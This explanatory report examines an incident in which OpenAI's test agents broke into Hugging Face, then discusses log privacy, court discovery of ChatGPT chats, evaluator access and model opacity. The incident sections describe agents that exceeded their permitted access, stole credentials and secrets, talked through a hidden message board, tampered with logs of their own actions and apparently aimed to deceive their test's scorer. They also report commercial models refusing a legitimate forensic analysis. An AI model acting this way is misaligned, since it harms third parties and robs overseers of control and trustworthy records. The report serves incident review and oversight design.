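OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. By then, OpenAI's own agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for four days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test.

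### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. It could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model the system used.

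On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It reconstructs about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. While stopping the intrusion, staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base. They matched those logs with records from Hugging Face's own systems. Without the recovered logs, the account would have had large gaps, particularly for the first two days, before the agents got in.

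The warning signs were hard to read at the time because the attack involved so many actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that rise to 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July. At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read the whole reconstruction. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority soon enough.

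Hugging Face used AI for the analysis too, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Any company that expects to investigate this way should choose its model beforehand and test it on realistic attack logs.

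The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and that decoding the traffic revealed the rest. If 100 credentials had leaked, a company that cancelled only those found by the simple search would have left 75 working. Companies therefore have a strong reason to replace every credential the intruder might have reached, even before the investigation is complete. Hugging Face began a wider replacement of this kind, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists mass replacement among the responses that worked.

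An agent's own logs can also be wrong about what it did. The Cloud Security Alliance lists invented log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack, and the post-mortem's author at SANS would rather rebuild machines from clean copies than trace an attack path that an agent may have made up. Rebuilding restores service safely but doesn't show whose data the intruder read, so the company still has to compare the agent's logs with its own records before deciding whom to notify.

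### What the match on 20 July added

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that no longer worked.

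| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | An AI agent system with an unknown operator | Test agents holding Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack that Hugging Face disclosed |
| What did they reach? | The systems and data that the intruder opened | What agents tried, and what they told each other they had found | Which of the agents' reported successes were real |
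| How many agents took part, and why? | Many short-lived sessions, with few clues to motive | Each agent's transcript, including its reasoning | How each agent's plan led to particular actions |

OpenAI's transcripts contained far more than anyone had read by 19 July. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that later reviewed the incident within limits OpenAI set, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own records.

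The agents' motives were not entirely clear from the transcripts. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

Companies could find such a match sooner. After a break-in, the victim could send its business contacts a fingerprint of each stolen credential and ask them to search their own logs. Because the credentials are long and random, nobody could recover them from the fingerprints. OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board on 11 July, so a search by OpenAI on 16 July might have found them if it had covered the message board.

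### Shared credentials and reachable secrets

OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for the package store. The agents used it to leave each other messages and didn't need to exploit any flaw. Responders removed the credential from the jobs when they rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents then found another way to communicate.

The damage on 19 July shows how much an intruder can reach from one foothold. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. On the same day, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, and used it to become administrators again. Because a signing key can create new credentials, revoking the old ones does not help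 much while an intruder still has the key.

Hugging Face had similar weaknesses. Somebody had mistakenly given one shared account administrator rights over several groups of machines, and the agents obtained its credential. The company lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the flaws that a capable human attacker could also have used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the same problems and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of accounts that programs use.

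### Records that nobody was reading

OpenAI's logging worked better than its access controls. The company could later date the first stray file to the minute, but most of its records were useful only after the incident. Its automated review of reasoning traces had focused more on staff who used its models for coding than on research jobs like these.

Hugging Face had a different problem. Its systems logged the encoded traffic, but its staff couldn't read most of it until they had worked out the encoding, so the record was complete but of little use during the attack.

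### Three warnings at OpenAI

The most costly failures were in escalation, because OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in.

In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone's report for Bloomberg, dates the company's knowledge to late May, but it is more accurate to say that one team knew then.

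On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Suspicious activity is easy to explain in a hacking test, since the agents are supposed to be hacking something. But responders have to check whether the job had permission to do what it did, as well as which job caused the alert. Permission to attack a practice target does not include permission to scan OpenAI's research network.

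On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorized. They treated the package store as compromised, and the hacking tests resumed two days later on the rebuilt version. The repair fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, but the agents were just as persistent as before and regained internet access within a day.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. They look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because responders also saw many alerts that turned out not to matter. Even so, by 27 June the company had connected the alert to the test and to the message board, and stopping one test run would have had little downside.

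### Thirty minutes to rule out a threat

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning traces to training and testing of its strongest models, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

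This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. It could also have limited the damage on 19 July. If OpenAI had notified staff 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert and they had needed another 30 minutes to decide, the pause would have come at 13:03. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

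The company is also developing tools to end whole categories of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause. Much of the attack on Hugging Face's systems took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has made a similar change so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day.

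OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor produced 20 false severe alerts a day and staff could clear 15 in time, the pause rule would interrupt five experiments a day, and researchers would soon press for exceptions. An alert on 9 or 10 July would also have come about six weeks after an internal team had seen agents on the internet. The new escalation rules may therefore matter more than the new monitor.

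### Activity from May that surfaced in September

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was still investigating, and later updates added accounts on other services that its agents had used. Outsiders were still finding activity about a month after the August report. Reuters reported in September that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had traced the agents' probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, describes two user accounts that the agents took over and used to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers.

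The researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for ways in, and found no sign that the agents succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. Its August report mentions one agent using a public token that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing appeared to go further than that.

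Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, so it couldn't include anything from May. Investigators who find a stolen credential should therefore search for every earlier use of it, as far back as the logs go.

### Four intervals to measure

A company can judge its routine by how long it takes to detect an incident, attribute it, revoke the credentials involved and notify those affected. In the table, the times for detection, attribution and notification start on 11 July, when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's live systems.

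| Interval | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | At most two and a half days | Eight days, through an alert about later activity |
| Attribute | Nine days, with OpenAI's help | Nine days, with Hugging Face's help |
| Revoke | At most five days for the credentials it knew were affected | Eight hours for an administrator account that an agent created on 19 July |
| Notify | Five days to a public statement | Nine days to Hugging Face, ten to a public statement |

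The measured delay depends heavily on which event it is counted from. OpenAI took about a day to connect its alert of 19 July with Hugging Face, but by then nearly eight weeks had passed since its staff first noticed agents on the internet. A reviewer should count from the first harmful action, even if the company discovers it much later, and correct the figures when new evidence appears.

Notification took much longer, 84 days, in a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June and notification followed on 10 September. Those two dates don't show whether the delay came in noticing the access, tracing it or deciding whom to tell. A company that records all four intervals can see which step needs more staff or clearer rules.

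The reviewer should report the slowest detection time as well as the median, because the median can hide a long delay. If nine incidents take an hour each to detect and a tenth takes 84 days, the median is still one hour.

The online shop can collect these figures before an attack happens. Its security team can plant a decoy payment key, which moves no money, where the refund agent can read it, then have a tester use the key on a weekday afternoon and again at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The team records how long staff take to notice the activity, trace the key to the agent, cancel the key and call the payment service.

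## Deciding who may see the logs, and how much

A more detailed log lets an investigator answer more questions, but it also does more harm if the wrong people read it. To trace a decoy key back to the refund agent, the online shop's security team has to open records about every customer the agent served that night. Some of those customers will have mentioned an illness, or a divorce that explains a change of address. An attacker who reads the same records learns that refunds of up to 200 euros go through without a person's approval, that the gate stops paying at 3,000 euros a day, and which messages have fooled the model before. A competitor could learn which supplier's lamps keep arriving broken.

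### When the log becomes the leak

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model. Most of the about 30 web addresses they found looked harmless, but within minutes they also found two unusual open ports leading to a database that anyone could query from an ordinary browser without a password.

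One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest dated 6 January. They contained users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Visitors had full control of the database, so an intruder could probably have altered or deleted the entries as well as read them. Depending on the database's settings, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz looked only at what the database contained, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the gap. Wiz did not say whether anyone else had got in first. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January.

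DeepSeek lets anyone download R1's weights, so its logs were more sensitive than the model. The fault was ordinary, and exploiting it didn't require tricking an AI. It would have done much less damage if DeepSeek had removed the keys before writing the log, and had encrypted the conversations and stored them elsewhere. A visitor would then have seen little more than times and the names of services.

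### Ways to see less and still check

A company can limit what people see in a log in several ways, and most of them rule out some kind of inquiry.

| Means | What it hides | What inquiry it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture: software removes details before it writes the record | Card numbers, keys or addresses, from everyone and permanently | Checking a removed detail, such as the address a customer gave |
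| Pseudonyms: a code replaces each name, and a separate table links the two | Names, from anyone without the table | Contacting the customers affected, without help from whoever holds the table |
| Encryption under keys held by two parties | The text of messages, from either party alone | Searching every message for a phrase |
| Access for a stated reason | Everything outside the approved request | Browsing for problems that nobody suspects yet |
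| A log of who reads the log | Nothing, though it discourages snooping | None, but it can warn a suspect who is able to see it |
| Aggregate reports | Individual cases | Finding out what happened to one customer |

Redaction at capture gives the strongest protection, but nobody can reverse it. Software that deletes every 16-digit number will miss a card number a customer spells out in words and may delete a parcel number an investigator needs. The shop should therefore redact at capture only what no investigation will need, such as passwords and card security codes, and protect the rest in ways it can reverse.

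Pseudonyms are reversible, but they don't always hide who a customer is. The log may list someone as "Customer 3107" and still contain a message that begins with the customer's name. The shop also has to decide how long each code lasts. Changing the codes every month prevents a thief who copies the log from following one customer for a year, but it also prevents a reviewer from spotting a customer who reports a broken lamp every six weeks.

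Two parties can share control of a key by splitting it. Suppose the key to the lamp customer's message is the number 7294. The shop picks a random number, 3815, and gives it to the security team. It subtracts that number from the key and gives the result, 3479, to its data protection officer. (If the result were negative, the shop would add 10,000.) The shop must then destroy its copy of the whole key. The two numbers add up to 7294, but either one alone is compatible with every possible four-digit key. Real keys are far longer.

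This arrangement has practical drawbacks. Any software that scans messages for hidden instructions must do so before the shop encrypts them. If the officer loses the second number, nobody can read the message again, so the shop needs a sealed spare. One manager may also be able to order both employees to cooperate. An outside lawyer or auditor would be a more independent keyholder, but might not be reachable at night or on weekends.

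Requiring a stated reason works like the two-hour access to model weights described earlier. A person who wants to read the logs gives an incident number, the conversations needed and an end date, and someone else approves the request. Routine checks, such as the daily sample of 20 refunds, need a standing reason, or the rule would block them. The record of who has read the logs should go to someone who doesn't run the main log and who can ask, for example, why an employee opened a complaint from their former partner.

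Aggregate reports can still expose individuals if someone subtracts one report from the next. Suppose the shop publishes a running total of refunds each day, showing 31 refunds worth 2,480 euros on Monday and 32 worth 2,740 on Tuesday. Anyone can work out that the shop made one refund of 260 euros, and a neighbour who has heard about the lamp will know who received it. The shop can prevent this by publishing less often and leaving out any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people.

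### Chat logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other publishers and authors have joined the case, which has become the largest public test of who may see an AI company's logs.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The court requires OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users delete |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to keep new conversations ends |
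| November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds the order |
| 15 January 2026 | Wang tells OpenAI to redo its redactions |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations |
| 9 July 2026 | News organizations ask the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence |

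The court order to keep conversations covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of OpenAI's API. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts rule out storage, because OpenAI had no records of their conversations. Those customers have the best protection against a court order, but if something goes wrong, they can't ask OpenAI for a record of what its model told them.

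The two sides settled the retention dispute in October 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to keep the same chat from a user in Paris. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

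OpenAI and the plaintiffs also disputed how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the Times first asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) quotes the company as objecting that it knew of no court ordering "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

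ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected the objection and found that Wang had weighed users' privacy properly. Lee (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, explains that the court relied on three protections: reducing the logs to a sample, removing identifying details, and restricting use of the logs by court order. Stein also noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. That argument is weak for chats that users had deleted, since few of those users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

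The court had a better reason for refusing OpenAI's search, which is that conversations containing no news articles are also evidence. To show that ChatGPT reproduces their work in one conversation out of every thousand, the publishers would need the other 999 too. If the court had allowed the search, they would also have had to trust OpenAI to search well for evidence against itself.

Removing identifying details is much harder in a conversation than in a table. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only vet on the island and my daughter has just been diagnosed with epilepsy." The sentence contains no name, but every neighbour would know who wrote it, and removing enough detail to protect the writer would leave almost nothing. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* therefore argues that Wang's order contradicted itself by demanding both whole conversations and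 thorough de-identification. It adds that scattered details are easier to connect in such a large collection. That risk is greatest if all of a person's chats carry the same code.

OpenAI redacted too much in its first attempt. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that Wang called the amount of redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to use a lighter touch. The plaintiffs later alleged that OpenAI had made about 19 billion automatic redactions and that these left the sample almost unusable. If that figure is right, the average was about 950 redactions per conversation.

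The 88 million conversations in the March order date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They matter because later conversations can't show how the system behaved without the filter. Wang's order told the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details, according to a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The talks on privacy safeguards took place in a confidential conference, so the users concerned could not follow them. Whitford and Rubenfeld had said in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that the talks would be held this way.

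The July motion accuses OpenAI of destroying millions of chat histories and misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its data. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". The fullest account, Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*, comes from the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

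OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the demand for the 20 million conversations, under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material irrelevant to the case. The privacy dispute has thus ended in a compromise in which the other side's lawyers can read ordinary people's conversations, but with details removed and limits on what they may take away. A neutral expert could instead have run searches written by both sides, which would have kept more of the conversations private but made it harder for the publishers to follow up an unexpected result with a new search.

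Strangers can gain access to chats without a lawsuit. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, but a company that resists a court's demand for chat logs on privacy grounds should expect questions about who reviews chats on its behalf.

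### How much is enough

A useful test for what a company should show is whether a named party with the power to act can answer a stated question without relying on the word of the party being checked. "More transparency" is a poor guide because it would justify publishing everything.

Each part of the test rules out a common substitute for checking. If the shop says its logs are "available for audit" but no auditor is assigned to read them, there is no named party. An auditor who finds refunds without approvals but can only tell the manager responsible isn't able to act. Without a stated question, nobody can tell whether the evidence is too little or too much. An auditor who works from a spreadsheet the shop prepared, even a detailed one, is relying on the shop's word.

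In the table, a user is someone the agent serves, and a business customer is a company that buys an AI service, as the shop does from its model supplier.

| Audience | Question | Least sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Why did the agent refuse my refund, and who has read my message? | The user's own records, the rule applied and the list of readers, with a regulator or court to appeal to |
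| Business customer | Did the supplier change the model we use, or open our data? | Signed records of model versions and of staff access to that customer's account, which an independent auditor has checked |
| Regulator | Did the company break the law in this case? | The full records of the case, and the power to demand matching records from other companies |
| Contracted auditor | Do the approvals work for refunds in general? | A random sample that the auditor draws from the payment service's list, with the approval for each |
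| Public | How often does the system cause harm, and has the company fixed the cause? | Totals and incident reports that an independent body has checked against the records |

The sample can be small. Suppose the auditor picks 60 refunds at random from the payment service's list and finds a valid approval for every one. If 5 per cent of all refunds lacked a valid approval, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be under 5 per cent (0.95^60). The auditor can therefore rule out a widespread failure with reasonable confidence, without reading any customer's messages. A few fraudulent refunds could still be missing from the sample, so the same evidence would not be enough for a fraud investigation.

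The public is in a weaker position than the other groups because most people can't inspect private records and have to trust whoever does. They can at least know who the inspectors are, who pays them and which records they were allowed to open.

### Letting evaluators in

An evaluator testing a powerful model may need to see more than logs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, divides such access into three levels.

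| Level | What the evaluator can see or do | Example of a question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Send requests, read the answers and consult basic documents | Can an ordinary user make the model break its rules? |
| Grey box | See some internal data and fuller documents, and retrain the model on chosen examples | What could the model do if somebody worked around its safeguards? |
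| White box | See the weights, internal calculations, training data and design records | Does the model contain a hidden behaviour that tests from outside would miss? |

The example questions are illustrations, and even white-box access may not be enough to answer the last one. The report also rates the security risks of seven types of access. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, since an evaluator, or someone who stole the evaluator's password, could plant a backdoor. Hurel and colleagues rate the danger of accidentally exposing test results as high, because the results describe a model's known weaknesses. Even black-box access carries a high risk that someone will learn to get around the safeguards.

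Giving outsiders a copy of a model can lead to a leak. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure environments from which nobody can export anything, credentials that expire automatically, background checks, and a reviewed log of each session. But if the company reviews an auditor's session log, it learns what the auditor suspects and could hide problems before the next visit. To prevent this, an outside body could hold the log until the audit ends.

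The ratings in Hurel and colleagues' study are the judgements of 39 experts, not measured rates of attack. Google, which would have to open its own models to such evaluators, supported the project. The study leaves out regulators, police and freely downloadable models. It found no agreed meaning of "adequate access" and doesn't supply one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise promises independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" without saying how much that is. No single level of access could be sufficient for every purpose. Black-box tests, for example, can prove that a model sometimes helps with a forbidden task, but not that it never will.

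### Seven days of OpenAI's records

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company gave METR and Redwood Research an unusual amount of access. According to Forlini, the two organizations talked to staff and received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. The access let both organizations challenge the usual media account of why the agents had attacked.

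OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in, but not the weeks when OpenAI's staff missed or misread the warnings, or 19 July, when agents read 956 of OpenAI's own secrets. METR and Redwood could therefore investigate what the agents did and why, but not why on-call staff had let a test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why that happened.

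OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, so the reviewers depended on it for a complete set. They could test for gaps by looking for agents that appear on the message board but have no transcript, or by comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's records. The second check matters more because METR and Redwood found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions.

OpenAI's report also left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and the company didn't answer Forlini's question about it. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell exactly how far the agents strayed from their instructions. A reviewer with the power to demand documents could have asked for it. METR and Redwood could publish their findings but didn't have that power.

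### What published prompts can't prove

xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts, made after the unauthorized change of May 2025, gives the public something to read but little means of checking it. A reader can object to a bad line. The reader can't tell whether the live system uses the published text, whether another program adds instructions to it, or whether xAI has retrained the model to behave differently under the same prompt. Publication also has a modest cost, since Hurel and colleagues rate access to a system's settings as a medium risk for attacks on its safeguards.

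An inspector with read-only access to the live system could compare the fingerprints of the live and published prompts. A monthly comparison would easily miss a change made at 3.15 in the morning and reversed the next day, so the inspector also needs a record of every prompt the system has loaded, written by a component that the prompt's editors don't control. That record would settle whether xAI publishes the prompts it uses, but it wouldn't show what the model does with them.

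### The strike on Minab

Military operations are the hardest case for outside checking. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

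Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The middle column of this table is partly inference from what each party has said.

| Party | What it could probably see | What it has said |
|---|---|---|
| US military | The target's file, the images, any warnings and the approval | The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November |
| Palantir | Its software's records, as far as the military lets a supplier read them | There is no evidence that its software was at fault |
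| Anthropic | Too little to know whether Claude was involved | A human makes the final decision, and its chief executive doesn't know what role, if any, Claude had |
| The public | Press reports and the companies' statements | Not applicable |

Outlook India reported Palantir's reply in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Next Web reported the remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June. Both replies may be accurate, but outsiders can't check either. "No evidence" means little unless we know which records Palantir could search. Amodei's admission suggests that a model's maker may be unable to find out how a customer used it in a secret operation, even when the customer is a government and the deaths are public knowledge.

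Saying that a human makes the final decision also leaves open how closely the human looked, which is the most important question. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had about 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven. The published accounts don't show which is closer to the truth, but a log would if it recorded when each reviewer opened a target's file, what the file contained and when the reviewer approved the strike.

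### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

The military has good reasons not to publish its targeting logs. The images in them would show an enemy what American satellites can see and how often they pass. A list of rejected targets would reveal where the enemy could safely hide its weapons, and a single intercepted message could get an informant killed. Removing names would not help much, because an enemy who knows when and where each bomb fell can match the records to the strikes. Even the average review time could help an enemy plan to overwhelm the reviewers with decoys.

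These reasons for keeping the log from the public apply much less to a few inspectors with security clearance who read the files in a secure room and take nothing away. The military already trusts some outsiders with such secrets, including Palantir's own cleared staff if they maintain the system. Unlike a supplier, an inspector would have no contract to protect.

Inspectors with security clearance can still depend on the defence department. The department can pick agreeable inspectors if it makes the appointments, and remove persistent ones if it controls their clearances. It might also show them only selected files or classify their report. A legislature could reduce these risks by appointing the inspectors, letting them choose which records to open, and giving them the right to announce when the military refuses access. The inspectors would also need the power to refer a case to prosecutors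 or to have the system suspended. Giving more people access to the logs does increase the chance of a leak. An inspection during a battle could also distract the people fighting it, so most inspections would have to wait until afterwards.

The public would then have to trust the inspectors, which is better only because the inspectors did not carry out the strike. For Minab, they could publish the age of the newest image in the file, whether the file contained a warning about the school, how many minutes the reviewer spent on it, and whether Claude wrote any of the text. Months after the strike, those answers would be of very little use to an enemy. If a model had recommended the target, the inspectors could also establish that from the log, but they might not be able to tell why.

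## Whether models too opaque to audit should be restricted

Some researchers, campaigners and judges conclude that a model shouldn't make certain decisions if even an inspector with every log can't tell why it made them. Others reply that people already rely on many things they can't explain, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "opaque" for several different problems, some of which are easy to fix.

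### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three reasons why people can't tell how an algorithm reached its output. The owner may keep it secret, the people examining it may lack the expertise to read it, or it may be too complex for even its makers to understand.

| Source of opacity | Example | What access rules can do | What logs can do |
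|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A company won't reveal the formula behind a risk score | Remove the problem, by giving the formula to the person affected or to an inspector | Show which version of the formula produced the score |
| Lack of expertise | A benefits claimant receives the program's code and can't read it | Help, if the claimant may bring an expert | Help, if someone puts the records into plain language |
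| Complexity | A language model with billions of weights refuses a claim | Let experts test the model, though they may still not learn why it refused | Preserve the inputs, so that experts can run the case again |

The case for restricting opaque models is strongest when the opacity comes from complexity, because disclosure can't fix that. But the best-known examples in the debate mostly involve secrecy.

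### The argument for restriction

The argument runs as follows.

1. Some decisions must be open to challenge by the people they affect.
2. A person needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it.
3. A log of what went into a model and what came out gives no reasons.
4. A model that yields no reasons should therefore not make those decisions.

A benefits office's log might show that application 614 went into a model at 9.02 and that the answer "refuse" came out at 9.03. That record may be complete and tamper-evident, but it contains no reasons for the refusal that the claimant could dispute.

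Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses COMPAS to illustrate the problem. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

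The short model is also easier to correct. If clerks enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly and their mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A defendant can see at once that the three-rule model was given the wrong age, but may never find a wrong answer used to calculate a secret score.

Rudin doesn't accept a second, simpler model as an explanation of an opaque one. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Even when they agree, they may use different factors. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

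Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The EU's later AI Act sets many requirements for high-risk systems but includes neither rule.

However, COMPAS supports a narrower conclusion than the general argument does. Rudin notes that the COMPAS documentation suggests people could read the model if its owner published it. If so, disclosure would be enough, without restricting complex models.

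### From a ban to an assessment

*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), from the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, called on public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using black-box systems. It applied the term to models that nobody had reviewed or validated, including ones the agencies had built themselves, rather than to all complex models. It said such systems should, at a minimum, be open to public auditing, testing and review. A model that nobody fully understands could meet that minimum if outsiders were able to test it.

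AI Now Institute co-founder Kate Crawford asked for "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions", according to the institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*. She added that an agency can sometimes publish how well a system performs without publishing its code.

In 2018 the institute turned its demand into a procedure, the algorithmic impact assessment. An agency would disclose how a system works, what data it needs and who will interpret its results, then inform the public and let outside researchers audit the system. Route Fifty's *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018) mentions that New Orleans had used Palantir's software for predictive policing for six years before journalists discovered it, a case that such a rule might have prevented.

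### The French ruling on self-learning algorithms

France comes closer to a prohibition. On 12 June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law that lets public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Council relied on several safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If the person appeals, the authority must decide again without relying only on the algorithm. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health or religion.

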